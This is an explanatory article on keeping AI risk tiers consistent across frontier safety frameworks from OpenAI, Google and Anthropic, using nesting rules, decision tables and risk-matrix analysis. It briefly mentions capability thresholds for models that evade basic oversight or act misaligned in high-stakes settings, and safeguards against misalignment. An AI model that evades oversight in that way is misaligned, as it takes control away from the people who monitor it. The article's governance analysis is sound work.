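# Keeping AI risk tiers consistent when they rest on the same evidence

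## What the tiers are, and when two of them contradict each other

Developers of the most capable AI models test each new model for abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. They report the results as labels. Some are tiers, which are ordered categories of capability or risk such as High and Critical. Others are verdicts, which answer one yes-or-no question about a model, such as whether it has reached a given level of ability. The larger companies publish the rules for these labels in documents called safety frameworks. Several labels often rest on the same few test results, and a reader who sees only the labels can't tell which to trust when two disagree.

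Larch, an invented model, solves 62 of 100 exercises in breaking into computer systems. Its developer decided beforehand that a score of 65 would be a sign of High cyber capability, so the test sheet records a pass. The public dashboard shows every score of 60 or more in red, which its legend defines as "has reached High". The verdict in the assessment report, which is based only on the same exercises, is "High not reached".

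The red band and the verdict contradict each other. The pass is consistent with both, because it means only that the score of 62 is below 65, and Larch might still have High capability that the exercises failed to bring out. If the developer redefines red in the legend as "scored 60 or more", the contradiction disappears, even though the model, score and colour haven't changed. Labels contradict each other when they cannot all be true under the framework's own definitions, so the definitions are the place to start looking for contradictions.

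### From a test score to a release

The path from a score like Larch's to a release decision has six steps: test score, indicative threshold, capability threshold, safeguard requirement, residual risk, and release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes all six and shows clearly how each leads to the next.

An indicative threshold is a score on one test, fixed in advance, that OpenAI takes as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The capability threshold is a description in words. For biology and chemistry, High means that the model can give meaningful help to a novice with a basic technical background in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. No automated test measures that directly, so the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, receives the scores in a report and judges the evidence as a whole, including how sound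 the tests were. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, attacks by human experts and work by outside evaluators.

If a model stays under the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it lacks High capability and stop there, but exceeding them is not enough to establish that a model has reached High. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some evaluations can help rule a threshold out, while passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. ("Passing" there means that the model managed the dangerous task, the reverse of Larch's pass.) Even a low score is weaker evidence than it looks, since OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later get from it.

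Once a model is over a capability threshold, the assessment moves from what it can do to what could happen if people had access to it. OpenAI staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, test how well the safeguards work, and estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. New evidence comes in at each step. Larch's 62 exercises, for example, don't test whether its refusals would hold up against a determined user. A later label can therefore legitimately be much milder than an earlier one.

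### How three companies fill the chain

OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Critical capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" tiers in 2025 because they played no part in its operations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, so all of this may soon change.

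Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers Google DeepMind's models and has two kinds of capability threshold. Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without precautions. Tracked Capability Levels, new in this version, are lower and concern significant harm. So far Google has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight. Google also sets an alert threshold below each Critical level, meant to be reached while there is still time to act. The findings "alert threshold reached" and "Critical level not reached" are therefore consistent, and the alert is designed to produce that combination. Google may raise an alert threshold if a model that reached it turns out to be far from the Critical level and its risks remain acceptable, so the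 same score can count as an alert in one month and not in another.

In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale that applied both to models and to the safeguards around them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the company narrowed its use of the term. From October 2024 an ASL meant only a group of safeguards, so "an ASL-3 model" no longer had a strict meaning. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define tests for the next level in advance, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, keeps ASLs as names for the protections on existing models. For future models it uses a table of four capability thresholds and Risk Reports, which Anthropic undertakes to publish every three to six months.

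| Link | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign that a threshold may be near | Indicative threshold on an automated test | Alert threshold, which may draw on expert assessment as well as scores | No score fixed in advance |
| Capability threshold | High, Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Known-type chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
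| Safeguards | A High or Critical standard | Mitigations in proportion to the risk; a recommended security level for each Critical level | A company plan for each threshold, beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Residual risk | Safeguards Report | Residual risk assessment, plus a safety case (a structured argument for safety) at Critical levels | "Remaining absolute risk" in the Risk Report |
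| Release | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | A governance body that must find the residual risk acceptable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with a statement of whether benefits justify the risks |

The bottom row affects what counts as a contradiction. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to not deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, so it would contradict itself by releasing a model whose residual risk it had judged too high. Anthropic has no such limit and instead weighs risks against benefits. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems. Anthropic could therefore call the remaining risk significant in a Risk Report and still defend the release without contradicting itself.

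### Contradiction or difference

Most apparent contradictions between tiers come from treating answers to two different questions as answers to the same one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include all three companies, separates thresholds for capability from thresholds for acceptable development or deployment. A capability threshold marks abilities that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. The deployment threshold applies only after a model has crossed the capability threshold, and is about whether the safeguards are good enough. The same model can therefore be rated "high capability" and "acceptable residual risk" at the same time.

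In one real case, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. OpenAI released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). "Critical" describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, which its test scores help measure. The finding about safeguards concerns the chance of severe harm with refusals, monitoring and restricted access in place.

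The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The labels "Critical" and "still in training" are consistent if those requirements meet a Critical standard and contradictory if they don't, even if the release safeguards are adequate.

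Labels also depend on when they were assigned. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) concluded only that the company could not rule out Critical capability. That is weaker than the September verdict but compatible with it, because OpenAI gathered more evidence in between. Developers sometimes go further and treat a model as if it had reached a threshold because they cannot rule that out, which is called precautionary designation. The same model can then be both "treated as High" and "not shown to be High" without contradiction.

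Before calling two labels contradictory, a reviewer should check that they concern the same question, the same date, and the same version and configuration of the model. The configuration is easy to miss. OpenAI measured Astra's published cyber results with the access it gives to approved security defenders, so a lower score from the ordinary product would not refute them. Dates can matter even when the model stays the same. Google may count the capabilities and safeguards of other companies' public models when it decides whether a residual risk is acceptable, so its decision can change when a competitor releases a model.

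What survives these checks falls into five kinds.

- Between tiers in one domain. A report lists a model as Critical for cybersecurity in one place and as below High in another, although Critical is meant to be the higher tier.

- Between tests and tier. Every score is over its indicative threshold and the verdict is still "High not reached". Under OpenAI's approach that is odd but not contradictory, since the Safety Advisory Group judges the whole of the evidence. It becomes a contradiction if the framework contains a fixed aggregation rule, one that turns several results into a single verdict, and the verdict departs from it.

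- Between tier and safeguards. The label is High and the developer releases the model without the safeguards that High requires. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was of this kind, and turned on whether a High cyber label required safeguards against misalignment by itself.

- Between models. A successor does better than its predecessor on the same dangerous tasks, under the same conditions, and receives a lower tier. Inherited verdicts carry a related danger. Google repeats its full capability assessment for a later version only when it finds a meaningful gain in capability that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk, so a missed gain would leave the new version with an old and possibly false verdict.

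- Between documents. One company describes the same model in two publications with labels that cannot both hold, or keeps a label and changes its meaning, as Anthropic did with ASLs.

### When a label carries a legal duty

Contradictions between documents have become more serious since California passed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, quotes the law's central requirement that a large frontier developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. Among other things, the framework must cover how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the law expressly allows thresholds with several tiers. Because the developer must comply with its own framework, if it publishes a rule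 tying a tier to a safeguard and then places a model in that tier, it has a legal reason to have the safeguard in place. A mistaken or ambiguous tier can then lead to a breach or a dispute about whether one occurred.

The duty applies to the document that the company puts forward under the act, which need not be its best-known one. Anthropic addresses the statute's definitions in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI published its document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, and OpenAI (2026) explained at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. The two frameworks use different names for much the same tiers. In biology, Tier 2 of the newer document repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of High almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats its definition of Critical. It would therefore be hard for OpenAI to announce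 a model as High in biology and then deny that it was in Tier 2.

The two documents define harm differently. In the newer one, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s bar for severe harm, so a risk can correctly be labeled systemic in one document and less than severe in the other.

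Cybersecurity is a harder case. OpenAI also uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of its framework under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires signatories to define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's highest published cybersecurity tier is Tier 3, which has the same definition as Critical, and OpenAI has declared that Astra meets Critical. Astra has therefore reached every cybersecurity tier, unless OpenAI has added a fourth since May or has one in the unpublished version of the framework.

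## Writing the rules that the tiers must obey

A reader can catch Larch's contradiction by eye, but a framework with three domains, two tiers in each, and separate safeguards for release and for development has too many combinations to keep in mind. It helps to rewrite the prose as rules that a person or a program can apply to one case at a time. The writer lists the yes-or-no facts that the framework depends on, finds the sentences that connect them (words such as "if", "before" and "until" usually mark them), and works out which combinations of facts each sentence excludes.

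The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. This rule is easy to write in logic. Let H stand for "the model has reached High", R for "OpenAI has released it" and S for "adequate safeguards are in place". The rule is then H ∧ R → S, where ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". It is broken only when the left side is true and the right side is false, so it puts no condition on a model that is below High or still unreleased.

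### Four facts, sixteen cases

Now add C, for "the model has reached Critical", and the nesting rule C → H. Four yes-or-no facts can combine in 16 ways.

| Case | High reached (H) | Critical reached (C) | Safeguards in place (S) | Released (R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | allowed |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | allowed |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no | allowed |
| 4 | no | no | yes | yes | allowed |
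| 5 | no | yes | no | no | breaks C → H |
| 6 | no | yes | no | yes | breaks C → H |
| 7 | no | yes | yes | no | breaks C → H |
| 8 | no | yes | yes | yes | breaks C → H |
| 9 | yes | no | no | no | allowed |
| 10 | yes | no | no | yes | breaks H ∧ R → S |
| 11 | yes | no | yes | no | allowed |
| 12 | yes | no | yes | yes | allowed |
| 13 | yes | yes | no | no | allowed |
| 14 | yes | yes | no | yes | breaks H ∧ R → S |
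| 15 | yes | yes | yes | no | allowed |
| 16 | yes | yes | yes | yes | allowed |

Nesting removes four cases and the release rule removes two, which leaves ten. Case 6 describes a Critical model on the market with no safeguards. The release rule doesn't exclude it, because that rule applies only to models rated High. Without nesting, 14 cases would remain, including case 6. So if a framework states the safeguards only for the lower tier and lets the higher tier inherit them, the safety of its most dangerous models depends on nesting.

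Ten allowed combinations are still too many for OpenAI, because they include case 13, a Critical model that has no safeguards and stays in the laboratory. OpenAI has committed to halt development in that case. To express that commitment, we need a fifth fact, D, for "development continues", and roughly the rule C ∧ D → S. The rules then allow 19 of the 32 combinations.

S now covers too much, because it should mean the High standard for a High model and the Critical standard for a Critical model. R needs splitting too, because a High cybersecurity model needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. In AI self-improvement, a High model needs security controls but no misuse safeguards. A faithful version of the framework has a separate letter for each standard and each kind of deployment, and separate release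 rules for each domain.

Splitting the letters doesn't help if nobody can tell whether S is true. Under the High standard, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from misuse. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, objects that this sounds "necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level". The objection is right about checking, because a program can test whether OpenAI's labels agree with one another but has to take the value of S from OpenAI's own judgment.

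### The rules in general form

The same ideas apply to any number of tiers. The tiers in one domain have numbers that rise from 0, which means "below the lowest named tier". A case x is one model, in a fixed version and configuration, with the evidence available on a fixed date. T(x, k) means that x meets the conditions of tier k, and A(x, k) means that the developer labels x as tier k. The notation x ≤ y means that the evidence of danger is at least as strong for y as for x.

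| Rule | In words | In symbols | Logic or policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting | A model that meets a tier's conditions also meets those of the tier below | T(x, k+1) → T(x, k) | Logic if the higher definition contains the lower one, otherwise policy |
| Monotonicity | Stronger evidence of danger never lowers the tier | If x ≤ y, A(x, j) and A(y, k), then j ≤ k | Policy |
| Completeness | Every case gets a label | For every x there is some k with A(x, k) | Policy |
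| Exclusivity | No case gets two labels | If A(x, j) and A(x, k), then j = k | Logic if the label means "highest tier reached", otherwise policy |

The release rule H ∧ R → S is also policy. Logic alone requires only that no model both have and lack the same label, and that a developer who adopts a rule accept what follows from it. A developer may reject any of the policy rules as long as nothing else in its framework relies on them.

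Anthropic's current policy, for instance, doesn't nest its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons concerns significant help for people with basic technical training. The threshold for novel weapons concerns a model that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, enabling a well-resourced team to develop such a weapon. Anthropic names the thresholds after the kind of weapon instead of numbering them as levels, so a model could cross either one alone without making the policy inconsistent. The protections still build on each other, since for novel weapons Anthropic plans safeguards at least as strong as those for known weapons, applied to a wider set of uses.

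The tiers can be nested while their labels are exclusive. Every model that meets the conditions for Critical also meets those for High, but each model gets only the label of the highest tier it meets. Astra therefore meets the conditions of both tiers and is labeled Critical. In August 2026 OpenAI used the labels in this exclusive way when it described earlier models as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". A release rule must refer to the conditions, because a program that read H as "the label is High" would find H false for Astra and skip the High safeguards.

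Labeling each model with the highest tier it reaches also ensures completeness, provided that tier 0 has no conditions. It does not ensure nesting, because a model that met the Critical conditions but failed the High ones would still get exactly one label, and the label would not show the failure.

Monotonicity depends on what counts as stronger evidence, and a higher score doesn't always qualify. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, that the model might have seen the material in training, and built a second test from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. A score of 100% on a contaminated test can be weaker evidence than 80% on a clean one, so a developer could put the model with the perfect score in a lower tier without violating monotonicity. If one model is better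 at finding flaws and another is better at exploiting them, monotonicity doesn't determine which should have the higher tier.

### Finding gaps and overlaps by machine

Completeness and exclusivity are the easiest rules to check automatically, because programmers have used decision tables since the 1960s and have long worried about gaps and overlaps in them. A decision table has a column for each input, a column for the outcome, and a row for each rule. Suppose Larch's developer adds a second kind of evidence, a trial in which expert attackers try to complete an attack with the model's help, and writes this table.

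| Rule | Score out of 100 | Experts complete an attack | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 or more | yes or no | High |
| B | under 60 | yes or no | Below High |
| C | any | yes | High |

Larch scored 62, so if the experts fail, no rule gives it a label. If a model scores 50 and the experts succeed, rule B labels it "Below High" and rule C labels it "High". Rules A and C also both apply to a model that scores 70 and helps the experts succeed, but they give it the same label.

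The common notation for such tables is *Decision Model and Notation* (DMN), published by the Object Management Group (OMG, 2024), a software standards body. Each DMN table has a "hit policy", which states what happens when several rules match. Under "unique", at most one rule may match any case. Under "any", several may match if they agree. Under "priority" or "first", the highest-ranked matching rule applies. Larch's table fails "unique" and "any". Moving rule C to the top and choosing "first" resolves the conflict in favor of caution, but the gap from 60 to 64 remains.

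A table may not satisfy its own declarations. In *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016) turned the declarations into formulas and wrote programs to check whether a table satisfies them. The programs treat each rule as a box in a space with one dimension per input column. Two rules overlap where their boxes intersect, and a rule is missing wherever no box covers the space. To avoid comparing every pair of boxes, the programs sweep along one column, list the rules that apply at each point, and take only those rules on to the next column. The formulas also define a "masked" rule, which can never take effect because a higher-ranked rule covers all its cases.

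They tested the programs on nine tables derived from loan data, each with roughly 500 to 1,500 rules and three to seven columns, after deliberately damaging a tenth of the rules. The slowest check took about 31 seconds on one processor core. No published safety framework is nearly that large, so checking one takes little computing time, and nearly all the work is in turning its prose into table rows.

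A developer can also enter the rules into a general logic solver such as Z3 and ask whether any possible case matches none of them, or whether a model can be Critical without being High. Calvanese and colleagues point out that a solver's basic answer is only yes or no, without a list of the missing rules or overlapping pairs. This hardly matters when the rules use only a few facts, because a solver can usually produce one offending case, and the developer can fix it and ask again.

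When no rule in a DMN table matches, the result is the table's default value if it has one and empty otherwise. OMG forbids a default in a table declared complete. If Larch's table had "Below High" as its default, Larch would be cleared without anyone having decided to clear it. An empty result would at least show that a person needs to review the case.

The rules must also handle tests that haven't finished. In *First (and priority) hit policy are unpredictable with partial input*, a problem report on the standard, Wijngaard observed that a low-ranked rule can produce an answer before a higher-ranked one has its input. In the repaired Larch table, a model with a score of 50 would be "Below High" until the expert trial ended and might then change to "High". "Not yet tested" should therefore be its own input value, with a row that withholds the label.

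Whether a table is complete can also depend on facts outside it. *Semantic DMN* (Calvanese, Montali and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a port that decides which cargo ships may enter. Its table has no rule for a ship at least 320 metres long with a draft of 10 metres or less, but this is not a gap, because the list of ship types includes no such ship. The paper also identifies a fault that appears only when two tables are linked. Under the port's refueling table, ships longer than 350 metres go to an outdoor station if they carry more than 3 milligrams of cargo residue per square centimetre. But the entry table bars those ships, because its limit for large ships is 0.25 milligrams, so no ship ever refuels outdoors.

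Under the rule "Critical implies High", a tier table has no row for "Critical but not High". A developer who leaves out that row is assuming that no such model can exist, and can check that assumption only against the tier definitions.

### Does a higher threshold imply the lower one?

Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks (zero-day exploits) with no human involved. The second is to devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A model is High if it removes the existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including" by automating operations end to end against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the work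 of finding and exploiting operationally relevant vulnerabilities.

When the higher tier's definition contains an "or", each branch must imply the lower tier by itself. The zero-day branch seems to do so, because a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in critical systems unaided has automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and those flaws would presumably count as operationally relevant. The novel-attack branch matches the end-to-end part of High, on the safe assumption that a hardened target also counts as a reasonably hardened one.

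Whether both branches imply High depends on how the word "including" is read. They do if automating such operations is by definition a way of removing bottlenecks, but they may not if removing bottlenecks is a separate requirement. For example, a model that carries out a brilliant new attack once in fifty tries, at a million dollars a try, arguably satisfies the novel-attack branch without having removed any bottleneck to attacking at scale. The first reading is more natural and OpenAI very likely intends it, but the implication depends on that reading and on an unstated assumption about targets, so it doesn't follow from logic alone.

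The test configuration can also break the implication. The 2025 wording of the zero-day branch refers to a "tool-augmented model", but the definition of High doesn't mention tools. A tester who gave the model tools for the Critical assessment but not the High one could find it Critical and not High. When OpenAI restated the definition in September 2026 to apply it to Astra, it dropped "tool-augmented" from the condition, though its summary of the finding still includes the phrase "the right tools and access".

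The failure is clearer in biology. A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. One way for it to be Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. A model might excel at design problems that only experts can pose but be useless to a novice who can't get a cell culture to grow, which would make it Critical but not High under these definitions. A model that good at biology would probably help novices too, but the definitions don't guarantee it, and the next model could be an exception. OpenAI could close the gap in both domains by stating in each Critical definition that the model also counts as High.

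Google's wording raises a different problem because it leaves unclear whether a model at the Critical level still meets the definition of the Tracked level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the Tracked Capability Level applies when a model helps actors with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of attacks "that could result in significant but not severe harm". The Critical level applies when the help results in additional expected harm at severe scale.

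Google describes its Tracked level with the phrase "significant but not severe", which can be read in two ways. If "not severe" caps the harm that a model can contribute to, the Tracked and Critical levels are separate bands, and a model that reaches the Critical level is no longer at the Tracked level. If the phrase describes only the attacks that matter for the Tracked level, a model at the Critical level will normally satisfy both, because a model that helps with a severe attack will usually help with a smaller one. Google introduces Tracked levels as capturing risks that may appear "at a lower capability threshold", which favors the second reading, since a model over a higher threshold is also over a lower one. However, its glossary repeats "significant but not severe".

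Google considers its deployment safeguards adequate if they make the added likelihood of harm acceptable for the levels that the model has reached. If each level covers only its own band of harm, a model at the Critical level has to pass that test only for severe harm, and its contribution to smaller attacks isn't assessed. The same safeguards would probably reduce both risks, so this gap may matter little in practice. Defining the lower level as "at least significant harm" would remove the doubt.

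Google's two Critical levels for AI research are not nested on any reading. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates as a result. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Only the acceleration level depends on how people have used the model. A newly trained model could therefore be capable of replacing every such team without having accelerated anything, because nobody has used it yet. It could then reach the acceleration level months later without any change to the model itself.

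Google recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, and says level 4 may include level 3's measures and more. A new model that met only the automation definition would therefore still get the stronger protection. But a reader who assumes that models must reach the two levels in order could wrongly conclude that a model that hasn't reached acceleration can't have reached automation.

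Anthropic covers the same ground with one threshold. It counts as crossed if Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. Because both conditions belong to a single threshold, crossing it doesn't have to imply that a lower one has been crossed. Anthropic accurately heads the column "Capability or usage threshold". However, the label "crossed" is less informative, because readers can't tell from it whether the company relied on an ability or a trend.

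### Models that fall between two clauses

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the last edition before version 3, has a gap in one clause that another clause closes. Its section on deployment lists two situations in which Anthropic may deploy a model. In the first, the model is "sufficiently far away" from the existing capability thresholds, and the basic ASL-2 safeguards are enough. In the second, the model has passed a threshold, and Anthropic has put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed that the model is sufficiently far from the next set of thresholds.

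Taken alone, the clause doesn't permit Anthropic to deploy a model just short of a threshold, however strong its safeguards, because the model is neither far from the threshold nor past it. The section on capability decisions covers this case. If Anthropic can't show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, it will "act as though the model has surpassed" it, which sends every in-between model to the ASL-3 branch. This procedure leaves no gap, because Anthropic either has or hasn't shown that a model is far enough below the threshold.

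Many models can end up in this position. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic anticipates a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still cannot rule the risk out. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

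Another footnote makes it unclear where the buffer ends. It says that when an assessment shows a model "just barely below" a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training until ASL-3 measures are in place. The footnote is attached to the sentence about models that are sufficiently far below the threshold and stay under ASL-2. If "just barely below" can count as sufficiently far, the buffer means very little. If it can't, the policy already requires ASL-3 for that model, and the footnote adds the officer's discretion over training. The second reading makes better sense of the policy, but the footnote's placement supports the first.

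The catching clause works less well one level up. Suppose a model has passed the threshold for helping people with basic training to make CBRN weapons, and Anthropic can't show that it is far enough from the next threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programs. The follow-up assessment uses the same procedure as the original one, but the catching clause prescribes an upgrade to ASL-3, which this model already has, and another follow-up assessment. Anthropic expected the next threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards but had not yet specified them. The deployment section gives no permission to deploy such a model, which is the cautious result, but only because there is no rule for the case.

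Even that result depends on which section one reads. The deployment section requires Anthropic to have "confirmed" that the model is sufficiently far from the next thresholds, but the executive summary requires only that Anthropic has "conducted" the follow-up assessment. A model whose follow-up assessment was inconclusive would therefore qualify for deployment under the executive summary but not under the deployment section.

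## Drawing risk bands that rank risks in the right order

Labels can follow every rule in the last section and still put the smaller of two risks in the higher band, because nesting and monotonicity only compare tiers with each other and with the evidence. Many assessments also sort risks by size, and the usual tool for this ranks some of them in the wrong order.

The usual measure of a risk's size is likelihood times severity. A 10% chance of $50 million in damage and a 50% chance of $10 million both come to $5 million. Assessors rarely have numbers that good, so they rate likelihood and severity in words and look up the pair in a grid called a risk matrix. Its cells are typically colored green, yellow and red, or labeled Low, Medium and High. In *Safety Risk Matrices*, the UK Ministry of Defence values the method for bringing the main risks to senior managers without swamping them in detail.

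*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) shows how a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order, using an example from Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, an American military standard, both arguably get the top frequency rating. The first leak is rated Medium because an ounce counts as negligible, and the second is rated High because ten pounds counts as marginal or critical. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The matrix doesn't reflect this difference because its top frequency band covers both one spill a week and 840.

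### The colourings that pass Cox's test

Cox proposed three conditions a matrix must meet for its colours to agree with the underlying products. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) works through them for scales from 0 to 1.

Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. It places no condition on yellow cells, but it rules out many designs. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because a curve of equal risk slopes down through the shared edge, so some risks on the green side are larger than some on the red side. A red cell also can't be in the bottom row. The lowest likelihood band starts at zero, so even its most severe cell contains risks close to zero, which are smaller than some in the green corner. For the same reason, a red cell can't be in the least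 severe column.

Betweenness requires that any line rising in both likelihood and severity from a green cell to a red one pass through a cell of another colour, so that a small change in the estimates never turns green straight into red. No two-by-two matrix can satisfy this requirement.

Consistent colouring is based on the principle that equal risks should have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because curves of equal risk slope across cells whose borders are horizontal and vertical. Cox therefore applies the principle only to the extremes, red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in green cells. It is green if it contains risks as small as those in other green cells and none as large as those in red cells. A cell is yellow if it lies between red and green cells, or if it contains both risks as large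 as those in red cells and risks as small as those in green cells.

Together the conditions make the whole bottom row and the whole left column green, and keep red out of the next row and column. With three colours, that leaves exactly one pattern for a three-by-three matrix:

| | Severity under 1/3 | Severity 1/3 to 2/3 | Severity over 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood over 2/3 | Low | Medium | High |
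| Likelihood 1/3 to 2/3 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Likelihood under 1/3 | Low | Low | Low |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one permitted pattern, in which the four cells in the top right corner are red. But most of the oil-industry papers in a review covered by JPT, a petroleum magazine, coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

The bottom row is a problem for AI because safety frameworks mostly concern rare catastrophes, and nearly all of those would fall in that row. In the matrix above, even a 30% chance of the worst outcome on the scale is Low. A developer can add rows until the bottom band covers only likelihoods under, say, one in a million, but the rule still requires that band to be green. The military standard breaks the rule by rating an improbable catastrophe Medium. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk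 matrices*, adopt the rule for weather warnings on practical grounds. If "unlikely but severe" weather gets a yellow warning, the warning never ends, because the chance of severe weather is always at least "unlikely".

### A reversal that survives the test

Suppose a data theft has likelihood 0.30 and severity 0.65, and a service outage has likelihood 0.34 and severity 0.34. The theft's risk is 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195, and the outage's is 0.34 × 0.34 = 0.116. The theft is the larger risk by about 70%, yet the matrix above puts it in a Low cell and the outage in a Medium one. This happens because the two likelihoods fall in different bands despite being close, while the two severities fall in the same band despite being far apart.

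Cox's conditions allow this reversal because they only require red risks to be larger than green ones. In this matrix, any product between 0.11 and 0.33 can occur in both Low and Medium cells, and any product between 0.44 and 0.67 in both Medium and High, so a reader can be sure only that a High risk is larger than a Low one. The reversal breaks monotonicity if "stronger evidence of danger" means a larger product. It doesn't if the phrase means at least as high on both axes, because the theft is higher on one axis and lower on the other.

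A risk matrix ranks risks less reliably when the likely risks are mild and the severe ones unlikely. As Eight to Late explains, ranking such risks at random can work better than using the matrix. AI misuse probably follows this pattern, with many small frauds and very few attempts at mass killing.

### Cutting the bands from the product

Multiplying first and drawing the bands afterwards fixes the order. If Low ends at 0.15 and High begins at 0.45, the theft becomes Medium and the outage becomes Low. No choice of cut-offs can reverse two risks, because the larger product reaches every cut-off that the smaller one reaches. Risks in the same band still get the same rating, even if their products differ.

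This works only if the severity scale has real units, such as deaths or dollars. If an assessor assigns 3 to a high likelihood and 2 to a moderate severity, those numbers are only labels for the categories, and as Krisper points out, nobody can say what their product, 6, means.

Poor estimates distort a risk score more than they appear to, because errors in likelihood and severity multiply. Suppose the assessor knows only that the theft's likelihood is between 0.10 and 0.60 and its severity between 0.40 and 0.90. The product could be anything from 0.04 to 0.54, a range that covers all three bands. The central estimate is still labelled "Medium", and that label looks as firm as it would with excellent data. Krisper proposes entering ranges instead of single numbers, simulating many combinations, and comparing the resulting spread of losses with what the organisation is willing to accept. This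 shows the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it.

### What the defenders of matrices say

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept Cox's mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Talbot (2018) argues that a matrix is useful because it gives some consistency, directs attention to the highest risks and provokes discussion, which is sometimes worth more than the rating. He concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In a further reply, he argues that critics examine poorly defined matrices without the inputs people use in practice, much as a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose doesn't reflect how people take the drug.

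That is a fair defence of a matrix used in a workshop, where the people who read the colour also heard the argument behind it. It is weaker for a published AI tier, because outside readers never hear the discussion and the tier may determine which safeguards the developer applies.

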